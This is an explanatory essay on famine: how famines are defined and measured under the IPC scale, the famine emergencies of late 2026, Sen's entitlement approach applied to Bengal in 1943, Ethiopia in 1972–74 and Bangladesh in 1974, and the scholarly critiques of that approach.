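# Famine, entitlement failure and the argument that democracy prevents slow disasters

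## What is a famine, and what makes it a slow disaster?

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred "in a functioning democracy", by which he meant, roughly, a state with regular contested elections, opposition parties and a press free to criticise. Massing (2003), in *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, wrote that Sen is associated with this claim as Adam Smith is with the "invisible hand".

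The claim matters beyond food because a famine takes months, sometimes years, to build. If Sen is right, ordinary political pressure can make a government notice a slow harm and stop it while most of the victims are still alive. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999) extends the point to "economic and social disasters in general" and describes famine as in many ways the easiest case to analyse. If elections and newspapers cannot stop a famine, they are unlikely to stop a harm that is harder to see, but success against famine would not prove that they can stop other disasters.

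A famine is a food crisis that raises deaths well above normal in a population. The economic historian Ó Gráda (2007) uses nearly the same definition in *Making Famine History*, and counts deaths from illnesses that hunger brings on as well as from starvation. Starvation, a narrower term, is the wasting and eventual death of a body from lack of food. Chronic undernutrition is a long-lasting lack of adequate food, which stunts growth and raises death rates year after year without a visible crisis. Sen's sentence is only about famine, and a country without famine can still have chronic undernutrition.

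Researchers measure a famine by its excess mortality, the number of deaths beyond what the same place and season would have had without the crisis. They need this measure because most famine victims die of infectious disease. A clinic's record of a child who died of diarrhoea during a famine looks much like one from the year before, so the famine shows up only in the total number of deaths. Ó Gráda attributes the deaths from disease to poverty, which brings poor hygiene and sanitation and puts medical care out of reach, so that the diseases of ordinary years still cause many of the extra deaths in famines in sub-Saharan Africa. Where public health systems work well, fewer people die overall, and literal starvation probably accounts for a larger share of the deaths.

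The number of extra deaths that makes a famine is a matter of convention. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* gives a toll of about 140 million deaths over the last century and a half, and uses the term "great famine" only for events that killed more than 100,000 people. Sen puts the deaths in China's famine of 1958–61 at nearly 30 million, while Ó Gráda cites an estimate of fewer than a thousand for a much-publicised famine in Malawi in 2002. The cut-off matters for Sen's claim. The 1999 essay says "no substantial famine", so a small famine in a democracy would not contradict it, but the sentence in the book has no such qualifier.

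### The five-phase scale

Governments and aid agencies now mostly rely on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) to classify food insecurity. This UN-backed system began in Somalia in 2004, and analysts use it in more than 30 countries. It has five phases, which IPC (2024) describes largely by what a household must do to eat.

| Phase | Name | Condition of households |
|---|---|---|
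| 1 | None/Minimal | They meet food and other basic needs without unusual measures |
| 2 | Stressed | They eat just enough but cannot pay for some other essentials |
| 3 | Crisis | They eat too little, or eat enough only by using up what they need to earn a living |
| 4 | Emergency | They have large food gaps, with very high malnutrition and excess deaths, or close the gaps by selling off what they own |
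| 5 | Catastrophe/Famine | They have exhausted every way of coping and face starvation and destitution |

Analysts assign an area the worst phase that at least 20 percent of its people have reached. Phase 5 is called Catastrophe for a household and Famine for an area. An area is formally in Famine only when it meets three thresholds together: at least one household in five faces an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished (dangerously thin for their height), and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. FEWS NET (2024), a famine early-warning network, specifies that these are deaths from outright starvation or from malnutrition and disease. In a district of 100,000 people, the third threshold means 20 deaths a day, or about 600 a month.

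When clear evidence exists for only two of the thresholds, analysts can still classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" if they judge from other information that the area has probably crossed the third. A committee of independent experts reviews each case. The IPC leaves the public declaration of famine to governments and international agencies. It also issues warnings of a "risk of famine", which describe a bad but realistic scenario rather than the most likely one.

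The three thresholds are crossed in sequence. A family runs short of food, then its children lose weight, and then infections kill people who would otherwise have fought them off. De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey point out in *Rethinking current famine classification* that rations in the west of the German-occupied Netherlands fell below 1,500 kilocalories a day in late 1944, three months before deaths began to rise. Mothers exposed to the famine in the last third of pregnancy had babies about 300 grams lighter than babies born before it.

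Events followed the same order in Sudan. In October 2026 allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reported a survey of two camps for displaced people in South Darfur, where 38 and 30.8 percent of children were acutely malnourished, both above the famine line. *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks*, from the aid organisation IRC, described child deaths in the surveyed camps as at emergency levels, while the official warning was still of a risk of famine.

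De Zwarte and colleagues think the mortality threshold is harmful. From December 2023 to October 2025, around 95 percent of Gaza's population was in Phase 3 or worse, but the review committee, lacking reliable data on deaths, did not find a famine until August 2025. A fixed death rate also treats populations unequally. Before the war, fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day in Gaza, so deaths from causes other than injury had to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, a six- or sevenfold rise would be enough. The researchers also argue that a test that depends on data gives authorities a reason to withhold it.

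Still, a fixed threshold is useful because it lets donors compare countries. But the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) tells governments not to wait for it, since Phase 4 already calls for urgent action and analysts can project a famine before one exists. The manual also says that by the time analysts confirm a famine, many people have already died and any response is late. The dispute is therefore partly about how people use the word. If ministers and donors act only when they hear "famine", more people die because the definition is strict. Paul Howe and Stephen Devereux set a lower threshold. On their scale, described in the World Peace Foundation's *Can we Compare Famines?*, "famine conditions" begin at one death per 10,000 people a day and acute malnutrition above 10 percent.

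### From a failed harvest to a rise in deaths

One bad harvest seldom causes a famine, even in very poor farming societies. Ó Gráda finds that the worst famines in history mostly followed two failed harvests in a row. Ireland might have escaped its Great Famine if blight had not struck the potato crop in both 1845 and 1846. Consecutive failures are rare. In Indian rice harvests between 1891 and 1947, back-to-back shortfalls of more than a fifth occurred in under 2 percent of cases, though that was still about six times as often as would be expected by chance.

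Howe (2018), in *Famine systems*, compared historical and recent crises and argued that they share a sequence: severe pressure on a population, a "hold" that keeps the pressure on, a downward spiral, a sudden rise in deaths, and finally a rebalancing. Howe (2024), in *How famines are formed*, gives Somalia in 2011 as an example of severe pressure. Successive droughts coincided with a worldwide rise in food prices, and clans with few outsiders to turn to for help suffered most. War can create similar pressure by driving farmers off their land and cutting the roads to market.

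At this point relief is cheap and does the most good, because families still have their animals, tools and seed. But it has to be based on a forecast, which can be wrong. The IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) withdrew a warning of possible famine among displaced people around the town of Baidoa because the severe floods in its worst-case scenario had not happened. A government that acts early will sometimes spend money to prevent a disaster that would never have happened, and when it does prevent one, it will have little evidence that it did.

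The hold is whatever keeps the pressure from easing. The next crop may be a year away after a failed harvest, world prices may stay high for many months, or an army may surround a city. Howe contrasts Leningrad, where the German siege let almost nothing through, with Sarajevo in the 1990s, where some aid and trade reached the population and helped prevent a famine. Help at this stage means getting supplies through, whether by importing food or by negotiating passage for convoys.

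Markets can make a food crisis worse. Food prices rise while wages fall because farmers hire fewer workers, and livestock prices fall because many families sell their animals at once. If grain doubles in price and a goat loses half its value, a family has to sell four goats to buy the grain that one used to buy. Labourers with no animals to sell depend on their wages, and there is less work for them. People can therefore starve even when the market has food, a possibility central to Sen's economic account of famine. Governments can help by restoring incomes, for instance by offering paid work on public projects, so that people can buy food for themselves.

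Without such help, families eat less and sell more of their belongings. In Phase 3 they get food by using up assets they need to earn a living, such as seed or a plough ox, which reduces their income the next year. In Phase 4 they sell whatever is left. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) describes the loss of income at that stage as irreversible. Many people leave for towns or camps in search of work or aid, and this forced movement can spread epidemics. Relief that reaches villages before people leave can prevent much of this.

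Then deaths climb, often steeply. According to Howe, this happens because people hold off the crisis for as long as they have anything left to sell or give up, and many of them run out at about the same time. Food alone is no longer enough, because infections cause most of the deaths. Clean water, vaccination and treatment for dehydration matter as much. Relief can still save many people at this stage, but others have already died, at a time when the signs were visible only in prices and wages.

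Deaths eventually fall again. This may be because of a good harvest or large-scale aid, or because the frailest people have already died, so a declining death rate is weak evidence that relief has worked. Howe acknowledges that the steep peak in deaths in his sequence is not universal, and the sequence gives the order of events but not how long each will last.

### Famine in late 2026

*El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026), released jointly by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the WFP on 27 November, lists 16 places where the agencies expect acute hunger to worsen by May 2027, up from 13 in June. In Sudan, they see a risk of famine until the end of January 2027 in 13 areas, all of them in the states of North Darfur and South Kordofan. Four counties of South Sudan are also at risk, though the latest analysis there ran only to July 2026. The risk has receded in Somalia,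 but 5.3 million people there are still projected to be in IPC Phase 3 or worse. The IPC ended its famine classification for Gaza in mid-December 2025, two months after a ceasefire, and FAO calls the improvement since then fragile.

Sudan is the largest of these emergencies. Nearly 19.5 million people, more than 40 percent of the population, were in acute food insecurity in May, 135,000 of them in Phase 5, according to IPC figures reported in *Sudan's famine risk worsened by conflict, draught and funding shortages, report says* (Associated Press, 2026). WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) warned that severe malnutrition put more than 825,000 children at risk of death during the year. Drought has since added to the effects of the war. The IPC's October alert, *SUDAN* (2026), described failed crops, falling incomes and rising cereal prices, which are the early steps of Howe's sequence. Fighting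 and lack of money already hold up aid.

Conflict is now the main driver of hunger in the hotspots. FAO and the WFP list it among the primary causes in 12 of the 16, including the five of greatest concern: Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Yemen and parts of Nigeria. El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disturbs rainfall across the tropics, accounts for most of the new entries on the list. Ó Gráda observes that twentieth-century famine deaths also had more to do with wars and civil strife than with harvest failure as such, and that even the western Netherlands, far richer than today's famine-prone countries, went hungry under occupation.

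The five worst hotspots have each been at the highest level of concern repeatedly since 2022, so lack of warning does not explain the present emergencies. Yet funding for food and nutrition aid there fell 62 percent, from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025.

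## How can people starve when there is food to buy?

In the Bengal famine of 1943, people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state protected. Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, pointed out that these deaths broke no law, because the dead had no money and so no legal claim to the food. Officials and scholars usually attributed famine to food availability decline, a fall in the total food supply per person, but this cannot explain why one family in a village starves and the next does not. Sen therefore asked what food each individual could lawfully get.

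### Endowment and entitlement

A person's endowment is what they own to begin with, such as land, animals, savings and the ability to work. In *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, Osmani (1993) also counts skills and community membership, since a citizen of a welfare state can claim benefits. Sen observes in *Hunger and Entitlements* that for most people the ability to work is about the only substantial asset.

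The exchange entitlement mapping is the relation between any endowment and the goods its owner could turn it into. It depends on wages, prices, crop yields, taxes, welfare payments and whether work is available. Applying it to a person's endowment gives the entitlement set, which contains every combination of goods that the person could lawfully obtain. A carpenter might be able to afford either 80 kilos of rice or 50 kilos and a blanket. He can avoid starvation as long as at least one combination in his entitlement set contains enough food.

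In symbols, let x be the endowment, E(x) the entitlement set, and F the set of all bundles that meet the person's minimum need for food. Without charity or theft, the person must starve if

E(x) ∩ F = ∅

which means that E(x) and F have no bundle in common. Sen calls the collection of endowments for which this holds the starvation set. For someone who only buys and sells, at fixed prices, the condition comes down to comparing two sums of money:

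p · x < m(p, F)

The left side is what the whole endowment would sell for at current prices p, and the right side is the cost of the cheapest adequate diet. So a family can become unable to feed itself if it loses something it owns or if what it owns buys less food than before.

The state's rules are also part of the mapping. Sen argued that rich countries avoid famine because of social security, not high average incomes. Unemployment in Britain and America was so high when he wrote that many people would have starved without benefits. A law that entitles a jobless person to a weekly payment enlarges that person's entitlement set even if the country grows no more food.

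Sen acknowledged limits to his account. It covers lawful ways of getting food, so it works badly where looting is important. In Szechwan in 1925, for example, one army carried off the grain and the next seized what remained. It also leaves out people who could buy food but refuse to eat it, and it explains starvation rather than the epidemics that cause many famine deaths.

The phrase "entitlement failure" can be overinterpreted. Osmani points out that, by definition, the entitlement set can shrink only if the endowment or the mapping changes. A drought that destroys a whole country's grain is therefore also an entitlement failure, because farmers lose their crops and everyone else faces higher prices. Investigators can use the framework to decide where to look, but they need separate evidence about harvests, wages and prices to show that a particular famine occurred without a large fall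 in the food supply.

### A labourer and a landowner

Sen separates two kinds of failure. A farmer who lives on his own crop and loses it suffers a direct entitlement failure. People who buy food by selling something else, such as fish, haircuts or a day's work, suffer a trade entitlement failure when their earnings no longer buy enough, either because they sell less or because the price of what they sell has fallen relative to the price of food.

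A hypothetical labourer earns 10 a day, and his family needs 60 kilos of rice a month. The amount of rice in his village stays the same.

| | Ordinary month | Crisis month |
|---|---|---|
| Days of work | 25 | 15 |
| Earnings | 250 | 150 |
| Price of rice per kilo | 2 | 6 |
| Rice he can buy | 125 kilos | 25 kilos |

In the ordinary month, his pay would buy twice the rice his family needs, so he has money for other things. In the crisis month, it buys less than half of what they need, even if he spends it all on rice. The price rise alone would have left them short, because a full month's pay of 250 buys under 42 kilos at the new price. The loss of work alone would not have, since 150 would still have bought 75 kilos at the old price. The village has at least as much rice as before, so other people are eating or storing the rice he can no longer afford.

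Suppose that a landowner in the same village has 300 kilos of rice from his own fields to use that month. He keeps 60 for his family and sells 240, earning 480 at the old price and 1,440 at the new one. The price rise that starves the labourer makes the landowner richer. If his crop had failed, he could have gone hungry even when his neighbours had good harvests, though he could have sold his land or borrowed against it.

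In an ordinary year, a sharecropper, who farms another man's land for a share of the crop, may be as poor as the labourer. But he is paid in rice, which he can eat whatever its market price. He is also less likely to lose all his work. When a storm destroys part of the crop, Sen notes, employers may dismiss some labourers, while sharecroppers all carry on with a smaller harvest.

### Bengal, 1943

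Sen estimated that the famine killed about three million people in Bengal, then a province of British India. The official figure was half that. The government's Famine Inquiry Commission blamed a serious shortage of rice. A cyclone, floods and a fungus had cut the winter harvest of 1942 to 83 percent of its average over the previous four years, and Japan's conquest of Burma had ended rice imports from there.

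Sen added up the harvests and imports that fed Bengal in 1943. The total was only about 5 percent below the average of the preceding five years, and it was 13 percent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. He then corrected for errors in the crop estimates, wheat imports, population growth and the late arrival of some of the 1943 imports, leaning towards the official view where he had to guess. Even then, supply per person was nearly 7 percent higher than in 1941. The calculation is weakest on rice left over from earlier years, because nobody had measured it. Sen could only show that average supply over the three years to 1943 was about the same as over the three years to 1941, which gives little reason to think that stocks had run down.

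Prices moved far more than supply. In Calcutta, the provincial capital, a maund of rice (about 37 kilos) cost 13 to 14 rupees wholesale in December 1942, 21 in March 1943, over 30 in May and 37 in August. Farm log books from Birbhum, a rural district, show that an unskilled man's daily wage rose by 35 percent between December 1941 and May 1943. Over the same period rice rose to more than five times its earlier price, so a day's work bought about a quarter as much rice as before. Barbers did worse, because hungry people stop paying for haircuts. By the summer a haircut in Birbhum was worth less than a fifth of the rice it had once bought.

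Sen called this a "boom famine". The government was paying for military construction largely by printing money, and people with war jobs could pay more for rice. Employers and officials had also set up schemes that guaranteed food to more than a million employees in Calcutta and their dependants. Most farm labourers were left out of both the boom and these schemes, but they had to compete for the same rice. In early 1943 farmers and traders held back stocks because they expected higher prices. Rice was much cheaper in other Indian provinces, but bans on exporting grain from them kept traders from bringing it in.

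Agricultural labourers made up by far the largest group of the dead. In five villages of Faridpur district, 40 percent of their families were "wiped off" during 1943, against 6 percent of peasant and sharecropper families. A much larger survey of 386 villages, led by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, recorded destitution rather than death. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6 percent of fishing families became destitute, compared with 4.6 percent of agricultural labourers' families and 1.3 percent of peasant and sharecropper families. Fishermen suffered because the authorities had removed all but the smallest boats from much of the river country, to keep them from a possible Japanese invasion force, and because the price of fish had then fallen far behind that of rice.

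The government missed all this partly because it was measuring the total supply of food rather than people's ability to buy it. In December 1942 it put India's rice shortage at 140,000 tons, which looked trivial beside a cereal crop of 60 to 70 million tons. The next month the viceroy, the head of the colonial government, pressed Bengal to send rice to Ceylon. Sen thought the official estimates of total supply were fairly accurate, and described the effort to find the "real shortage" as "a search in a dark room for a black cat which wasn't there". The death rate peaked in December 1943, mainly because of epidemics, just as Bengal was bringing in the largest rice harvest in its history.

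### Ethiopia, 1972–74

Ethiopia's famine was much smaller, killing an estimated 50,000 to 200,000 people in a population of about 27 million, and it began with a real crop failure. The main rains failed in the north-eastern province of Wollo in 1972, and the spring rains of 1973 almost failed too. But Sen found little sign of a large fall in food for the country as a whole. Using a government crop survey from November 1972, he calculated that national output would have been only 7 percent below normal even if the worst-hit districts had harvested nothing. According to UN figures, the average food supply in 1973 was 2,081 calories per person a day, slightly less than in 1972 but more than in 1970.

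Sen used grain prices to argue against the explanation that Wollo itself had too little food and that poor roads kept more from arriving. If people with money had been competing for scarce food, prices would have soared. In Dessie, Wollo's main grain market, maize cost 2 percent less in the famine year than its average over the previous three years, and white teff, a local staple, cost 3 percent more. Traders were also taking some food out of the province to Addis Ababa and Asmara. Wollo's farmers had lost their food and their income in the same harvest, so they could not pay anyone to bring grain in. Sen thought that money could have drawn food from elsewhere, so he treated the whole country's supply as the relevant one, though that choice is open to dispute.

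Other people then lost their livelihoods too. Farmers dismissed servants, turned out dependants who had worked for their keep, and stopped buying cloth from weavers. Sen had no wage series for Ethiopia, but he could calculate herders' losses. Herders normally get about half their calories from grain, which they buy by selling animals, because a calorie of animal food costs about twice as much as a calorie of grain. In Harerghe province, where the drought came later, they lost many animals, and the price of the surviving animals fell relative to grain. Together, these losses cut the grain an average herd could buy by 84 to 92 percent in the pastoral areas. In the Ogaden, where most of these herders lived, the change in prices hurt them more than the deaths of animals. Sen conceded that relying partly on herders' memories of earlier prices was a defective method, but the fall is so large that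 moderate errors would not remove it.

The deaths followed the same division. In Harerghe, mortality of children under five roughly tripled among herders but hardly changed among farming peoples. In Wollo, the Afar, a herding people, were probably the worst hit relative to their population. They had also lost some of their best dry-season pasture to commercial plantations just before the drought. But most of the victims in Wollo came from farming communities, which were far larger.

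### Bangladesh, 1974

Bangladesh's 1974 famine came when the country had more grain per person than in any other year from 1971 to 1975, about 4 percent more than in 1973. In the three districts that researchers identified as famine districts, rice output had risen by 22 percent in Mymensingh, 17 percent in Rangpur and 10 percent in Sylhet. Estimates of the deaths range from an official 26,000 to about a million in the six months from August.

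The Brahmaputra river flooded repeatedly between late June and September. The floods came at the busiest time of the farming year, so labourers lost work months before any damage to the winter crop could reduce the amount of rice in the country. By October 1974, rural wages had risen 48 percent in a year but the price of rice had risen 168 percent, so a day's pay bought only 55 percent as much rice. Between June and October alone, the amount of rice a day's wage could buy fell by 58 percent in Rangpur and Sylhet and by 70 percent in Mymensingh, the three steepest falls in the country.

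It is less clear why rice became so expensive. Its price had already risen by 69 percent between December 1973 and April 1974, before any flooding, and Sen left the full explanation to a study of demand and the money supply. He thought that fear of a poor winter harvest also played a part. Counting the harvest at the end of 1974 instead of the one at its beginning turns the year from a high point in rice production into a low one. Traders who expected a poor harvest would have held rice back while it was still plentiful, so the coming shortage may have helped to cause the famine.

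Bangladesh also provides the best figures on deaths by occupation. In villages that the Bangladesh Institute of Development Studies surveyed, 100 of every 1,000 people in transport workers' households died during the famine months, though this group was small. The rate was 88 among wage labourers, 53 among traders and 38 among farmers. Many of the farmers who went hungry had hardly any land. Of the households at the relief kitchens, 81 percent owned less than half an acre, compared with about a third of all rural households.

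### Giving people the means to buy food

If people starve because they cannot pay, giving them money or paid work can save them. The labourer in the example needs 360 to buy 60 kilos of rice at the crisis price, and he has 150. A relief project that paid him 21 a day for the ten days of work he had lost would make up the difference. Ten days' work at his old wage would still leave him short, because rice now costs three times as much.

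The money can also change where traders send food. Adam Smith's defence of the free grain trade had led British officials in India to expect merchants to supply hungry districts unaided. During the Orissa famine of 1865–66, a commissioner was disappointed by how little they brought. Sen argues that merchants respond to what people can pay, however badly others may need the food. That is also why Ireland exported large quantities of food to England during its famine in the 1840s. Once the hungry have cash, merchants have a reason to bring them grain. In *Hunger and Public Action*, Dreze and Sen (1989) treat this market response to income support as one part of famine prevention, together with state distribution of food to stop traders from colluding.

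How well cash relief works depends on whether more food can arrive. Suppose every labourer in the village receives the extra 210 but no more rice comes in. Families bid against one another, the price rises above 6, and 360 no longer buys 60 kilos. Sen found this argument in an 1800 essay by the economist Thomas Malthus and put it into a simple model. In the model, relief still helps the poor by moving some food to them from people who were eating more. But if there is too little food for everyone's minimum ration, no transfer of money can feed them all. If traders can instead bring in enough rice to lower the price to 4, the same 360 buys 90 kilos.

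For this reason, Sen wrote that ending a famine, whatever its cause, calls for a large public supply of food, which can feed people directly and discourage hoarding. The government of Bangladesh had little food to spare in 1974. Its grain imports in September and October were less than a fifth of what they had been a year earlier, and the United States was threatening to cut off food aid unless the country stopped selling jute to Cuba. Bangladesh gave in, but the autumn famine was largely over by the time American food began to arrive again. At their peak, Bangladesh's relief kitchens fed 4.35 million people, a little over 6 percent of the population, though the rations were small.

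Bengal's government had rules for this kind of relief in 1943. The Famine Code of 1883 required it to open public works as soon as it declared a famine, but it never declared one. The governor explained to the viceroy that the province did not have the food to give the prescribed ration. Meanwhile, the British government kept turning down the Indian government's requests for ships to bring in grain.

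## Does the entitlement account explain real famines?

Sen studied famines by asking which people lost command over food, and how. He found that major famines have happened without a large fall in the food supply. Critics have attacked both the method and the finding for four decades, but most of their evidence concerns only the finding.

Osmani distinguishes hypotheses from approaches. The claim that a crop failure caused a particular famine is a hypothesis, and it may be correct. Looking at total food per person to understand any famine is an approach, which Osmani believes Sen was really arguing against. Total food per person does not help explain a famine that has some other cause, and even after a failed harvest it does not show who will starve. Sen needed only a few famines without a fall in supply to make his case. He could accept that a fall in supply is sometimes enough to cause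 a famine while denying that every famine requires one.

Sen's early writing contributed to the misreading. In 1977 he defined "exchange entitlement" in a way that left out the food people grow for themselves, so a peasant who starved after losing his crop had not suffered an exchange entitlement failure. Entitlement failure therefore looked like a rival explanation to crop failure. *Poverty and Famines* widened the term to cover lost crops and lost assets, but many readers kept the old meaning. The development economist Stephen Devereux was not satisfied with the defence that readers had misunderstood Sen. He asked how so many academics could have misunderstood such a short, clear book, and Elahi (2023), in *FAD*, repeats the question.

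Osmani's defence also makes the framework untestable, because if famine is by definition mass entitlement failure, no famine can confirm or refute it. Critics can still test whether the finding is wrong, and they have tested it hardest on Bengal.

### How much rice did Bengal have?

Sen compared 1943 with 1941, when Bengal had no famine. *Synthesizing the Malthusian and Senian approaches on scarcity* (Daoud 2018) compares Sen's estimate with the Famine Inquiry Commission's and two later ones, by Omkar Goswami (1990) and M. Mufakharul Islam (2007). The last column of the table uses the same figures to compare 1943 with the average of the previous five years.

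| Estimate | Food counted | 1943 against 1941 | 1943 against 1938–42 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine Inquiry Commission | Rice | +13% | −5% |
| Sen | Rice and wheat | +11% | −7% |
| Goswami | Rice | −4% | −13% |
| Islam | Rice and wheat | −2% | −12% |

The estimates disagree about whether Bengal had more food in 1943 than in 1941, but all four put that year below the recent average. The 1941 baseline is also low. The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick, Sen's most persistent critic, wrote in a 1986 monograph that a poor winter crop had caused shortages and isolated outbreaks of famine in 1941, which relief measures contained. Osmani thinks Goswami's reconstruction comes closest to refuting Sen on Bengal.

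All these figures rest on poor data, because officials judged the standing crop by eye. The statistician Mahalanobis was already running a sample survey of Bengal's jute, but he could not persuade the government to extend it to rice. He complained in 1943 that official forecasts had too often been false alarms. The estimate for the 1940–41 crop was nearly 27 percent below the ten-year average, he wrote, "and yet nothing untoward had happened". If that crop was really much larger than the records show, Sen's comparison with 1941 fails. But officials estimated the 1942 crop in the same way, and that estimate could have been too high or too low.

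The estimate of Bengal's rice harvest may have been much too high because of the fungus. In a 2011 letter to The New York Review of Books, the historian Mark Tauger reported that none of the fifteen winter varieties grown at two rice research stations had resisted the disease, and that yields had often fallen to a tenth of their earlier level. Sen replied, as quoted in Tauger's second letter, that two stations could not represent a province of 27 districts. Tauger put the stations hundreds of miles apart, but Ó Gráda puts them about thirty kilometres apart. If Ó Gráda is right, they are weaker evidence for the rest of Bengal. How far the disease spread is unknown.

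Another of Bowbrick's objections does not depend on the crop figures. If Bengal had enough rice and millions of people starved, then others must have eaten more than usual, or rice must have been left over or wasted. Sen illustrated his theory with a poor community in which half of the poorest fifth suddenly have twice as much money. They eat more, the price rises, and the other half starve. Bowbrick calculated that if a tenth of Bengal's people had likewise gone from 14 ounces of food a day to 17, total consumption would have risen by only 1.8 percent. In *A Further Rejoinder*, Bowbrick added that the 100,000 new war workers and their families would have had to eat 60 to 120 times their normal amount to cause the famine, and that Calcutta's people ate less than usual in 1943.

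Hoarding does not easily explain the gap. A merchant who buys rice in January and sells it in August moves it to the months when it is scarcest. He reduces the year's supply only if he still has it when the next harvest comes in. Bowbrick found no sign of large stocks at the end of 1943. L. G. Pinnell, the official who managed Bengal's food supplies, offered at least 2,500 rupees to anyone who revealed a hidden store of 10,000 maunds, or about 370 tonnes, but nobody came forward. He concluded that there were countless small hoards, kept more from fear than greed.

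The multiples of 60 and 120 are unfair to Sen because his gainers also included Calcutta employees with guaranteed food and farmers who held back part of their crop. But the accounting principle is sound. Ó Gráda makes the same point more mildly, writing that if a famine comes purely from redistribution, the gainers should be easy to find. Sen identified likely gainers, but his evidence was about prices and wages, and he did not measure how much more they ate.

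Sen's 1986 reply, which Elahi quotes at length, accused Bowbrick of confusing a fall in supply over time with a shortage at one moment. War spending can push demand for rice above supply even when supply has not fallen. Sen could therefore deny that a fall in supply caused the famine without claiming that Bengal had adequate food. The distinction is valid, but it does not settle whether Bengal had enough rice to feed everyone, because extra spending raises the price of rice without changing how much there is to eat. Bowbrick had defined a shortage by what people needed to eat, not by what they could pay for.

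Elahi concluded that the dispute was more semantic than intellectual. Sen had first written of a "sharp" decline in food and later of a decline "over time", which Elahi took to mean a long-run trend. A fall from one year to the next is also a decline over time, so the phrases need not conflict. Bowbrick (2026), in *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi's Paper*, rejected Elahi's conclusion for a different reason, arguing that the dispute is about whether the rice existed. He says he has refuted Sen in thirteen independent ways and takes the lack of a detailed rebuttal as a strong sign that he is right. The lack of a rebuttal is poor evidence about the size of the harvest.

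Bowbrick now puts the rice supply at "possibly less than half" of Sen's figure. That is hard to believe, because a shortage that large would probably have killed far more than one person in twenty. By his own account, Bengal normally consumed 9.6 million tons of rice a year, or about 430 grams a day for each of its 61 million people. Half of that would give each person fewer than 800 calories a day from rice, which supplied 80 to 90 percent of the diet.

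Bowbrick makes a stronger case when he warns about the practical effects of misdiagnosing a famine. He distinguishes three kinds of shortage: one that fair rationing could solve, one in which rationing would leave everybody hungry but most people alive, and one in which people must starve unless food arrives from outside. Officials who mistake a severe shortage for a distribution problem will chase speculators and import too little food. The opposite mistake is less dangerous, because imported food also helps when distribution is the problem. Bowbrick argues that Bengal's government made the first, deadly mistake. It spent months trying to "break the Calcutta market" by selling grain to frighten hoarders, and a house-to-house search in June 1943 found little rice.

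Sen's complaint that the same government watched only total supply can also be right, since officials who rely on one total will be misled if it is wrong. But Bowbrick overstates his case when he says that Sen opposed measures to increase supply, because Sen recommended large public food supplies. Osmani compares Bowbrick's reasoning to thinking that the only way to help earthquake victims is to undo the earthquake. Relief workers can bring in food even when the original problem was its distribution.

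Ó Gráda leaves the question of Bengal open. He writes that if Tauger is right about the fungus, historians will have to revise the view that people or markets caused the famine, though he doubts that the harvest failed as badly as Ireland's did in the 1840s. He finds little evidence anywhere for a "pure" entitlement famine, with no fall in supply. In China, grain production peaked in 1958, then was 15 percent below that level in 1959 and 28 percent below it in 1960. Osmani notes that later research on Ethiopia also suggested a larger fall in food than Sen had found. Bangladesh's famine, in the peak grain year of 1974, fits Sen's finding better.

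### Four gaps in the framework

*Sen's Entitlement Approach* (Devereux, 2001) examines four limits that Sen had acknowledged. They are limits of the framework, so better harvest data would not remove them.

The formal definition of entitlement failure excludes people who starve by choice. Sen had in mind people who refuse food they could buy, but people more often go hungry to keep a plough ox or next year's seed. A family that does this has not suffered an entitlement failure, because it could sell the ox and eat, even though its children may die. An analyst can account for this by including what the family will need next year, but the condition for starvation then depends on a forecast of future prices and harvests.

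Disease is a larger gap in the entitlement account. According to Bowbrick, epidemics in Bengal killed as many people between November 1943 and July 1944 as had died earlier in the famine. Although an entitlement set can include medicine and clean water as well as rice, infection also depends on other people. A family with a full granary can catch cholera from hungry migrants, and its own entitlement set doesn't reflect that risk.

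Ownership is often unclear too, as with common grazing land or a family's grain store. Osmani counts whatever local custom recognises as property. This works while people agree on the custom. When commercial plantations took the Afar's dry-season pasture in Ethiopia, the herders and the state could have disagreed about whose land it was. Custom can also break down during a famine. Bowbrick's sources describe men in Bengal abandoning their wives and children, who lost their claim on the household's food although no law or price had changed.

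The fourth gap is food taken by force. Osmani excluded such seizures from the framework and called them very unusual on a mass scale. Eight years later, Devereux argued that violations of entitlement rules are typical of most contemporary famines. Conflict is a primary cause of most of the hunger emergencies of 2026, which supports Devereux's view.

### Can the framework include politics?

Devereux argues more broadly that Sen put economic causes ahead of political ones and started from individuals, even though institutions decide much of what individuals can claim. Daoud reports a similar criticism by the economist D. R. Basu, who argued in 1986 that power relations between Bengal's authorities, the central government and the ruling class ultimately determined people's entitlements. Other critics complained that the framework covers only the moment when people can no longer feed themselves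 and leaves out the years that led to it.

The framework can include the effects of political decisions. Removing boats from Bengal's rivers took away part of the fishermen's endowment, and banning grain exports from other provinces changed how much rice labourers could buy with their wages.

But this treats each decision as given. In the framework, Calcutta's ration schemes appear as a larger entitlement set for factory workers, but the reason for them, that the government put war industry first, has to come from outside it. So does the reason for the refusal to send ships. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* quotes the diary of Leopold Amery, the British minister responsible for India. Amery wrote that Churchill may have been right that "the starvation of anyhow under-fed Bengalis" mattered less than that of "sturdy Greeks", at least for the war, but that he made too little allowance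 for Britain's responsibility to its empire. Devereux fairly concludes that the framework needs a political analysis beside it, and Osmani's reading leaves room for one.

War is harder to fit into the account because entitlement means lawful command over food. If soldiers take a farmer's grain at gunpoint, he still legally owns it, so his entitlement set still contains enough to eat. He starves even though E(x) and F, in the notation used earlier, still have a bundle in common.

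Under the entitlement account, whether hunger counts as an entitlement failure depends on whether the food was taken legally. In the famine of 1932–33, the Soviet government collected grain from peasants through official procurement, and in August 1932 it introduced harsh penalties for stealing socialist property. These laws reduced what peasants could lawfully eat, so their hunger counts as an entitlement failure. If a militia had stolen the same grain, their legal entitlements would not have changed, and their hunger would not count. This distinction makes the definition a poor guide to famines in which a government or an army deliberately starves people.

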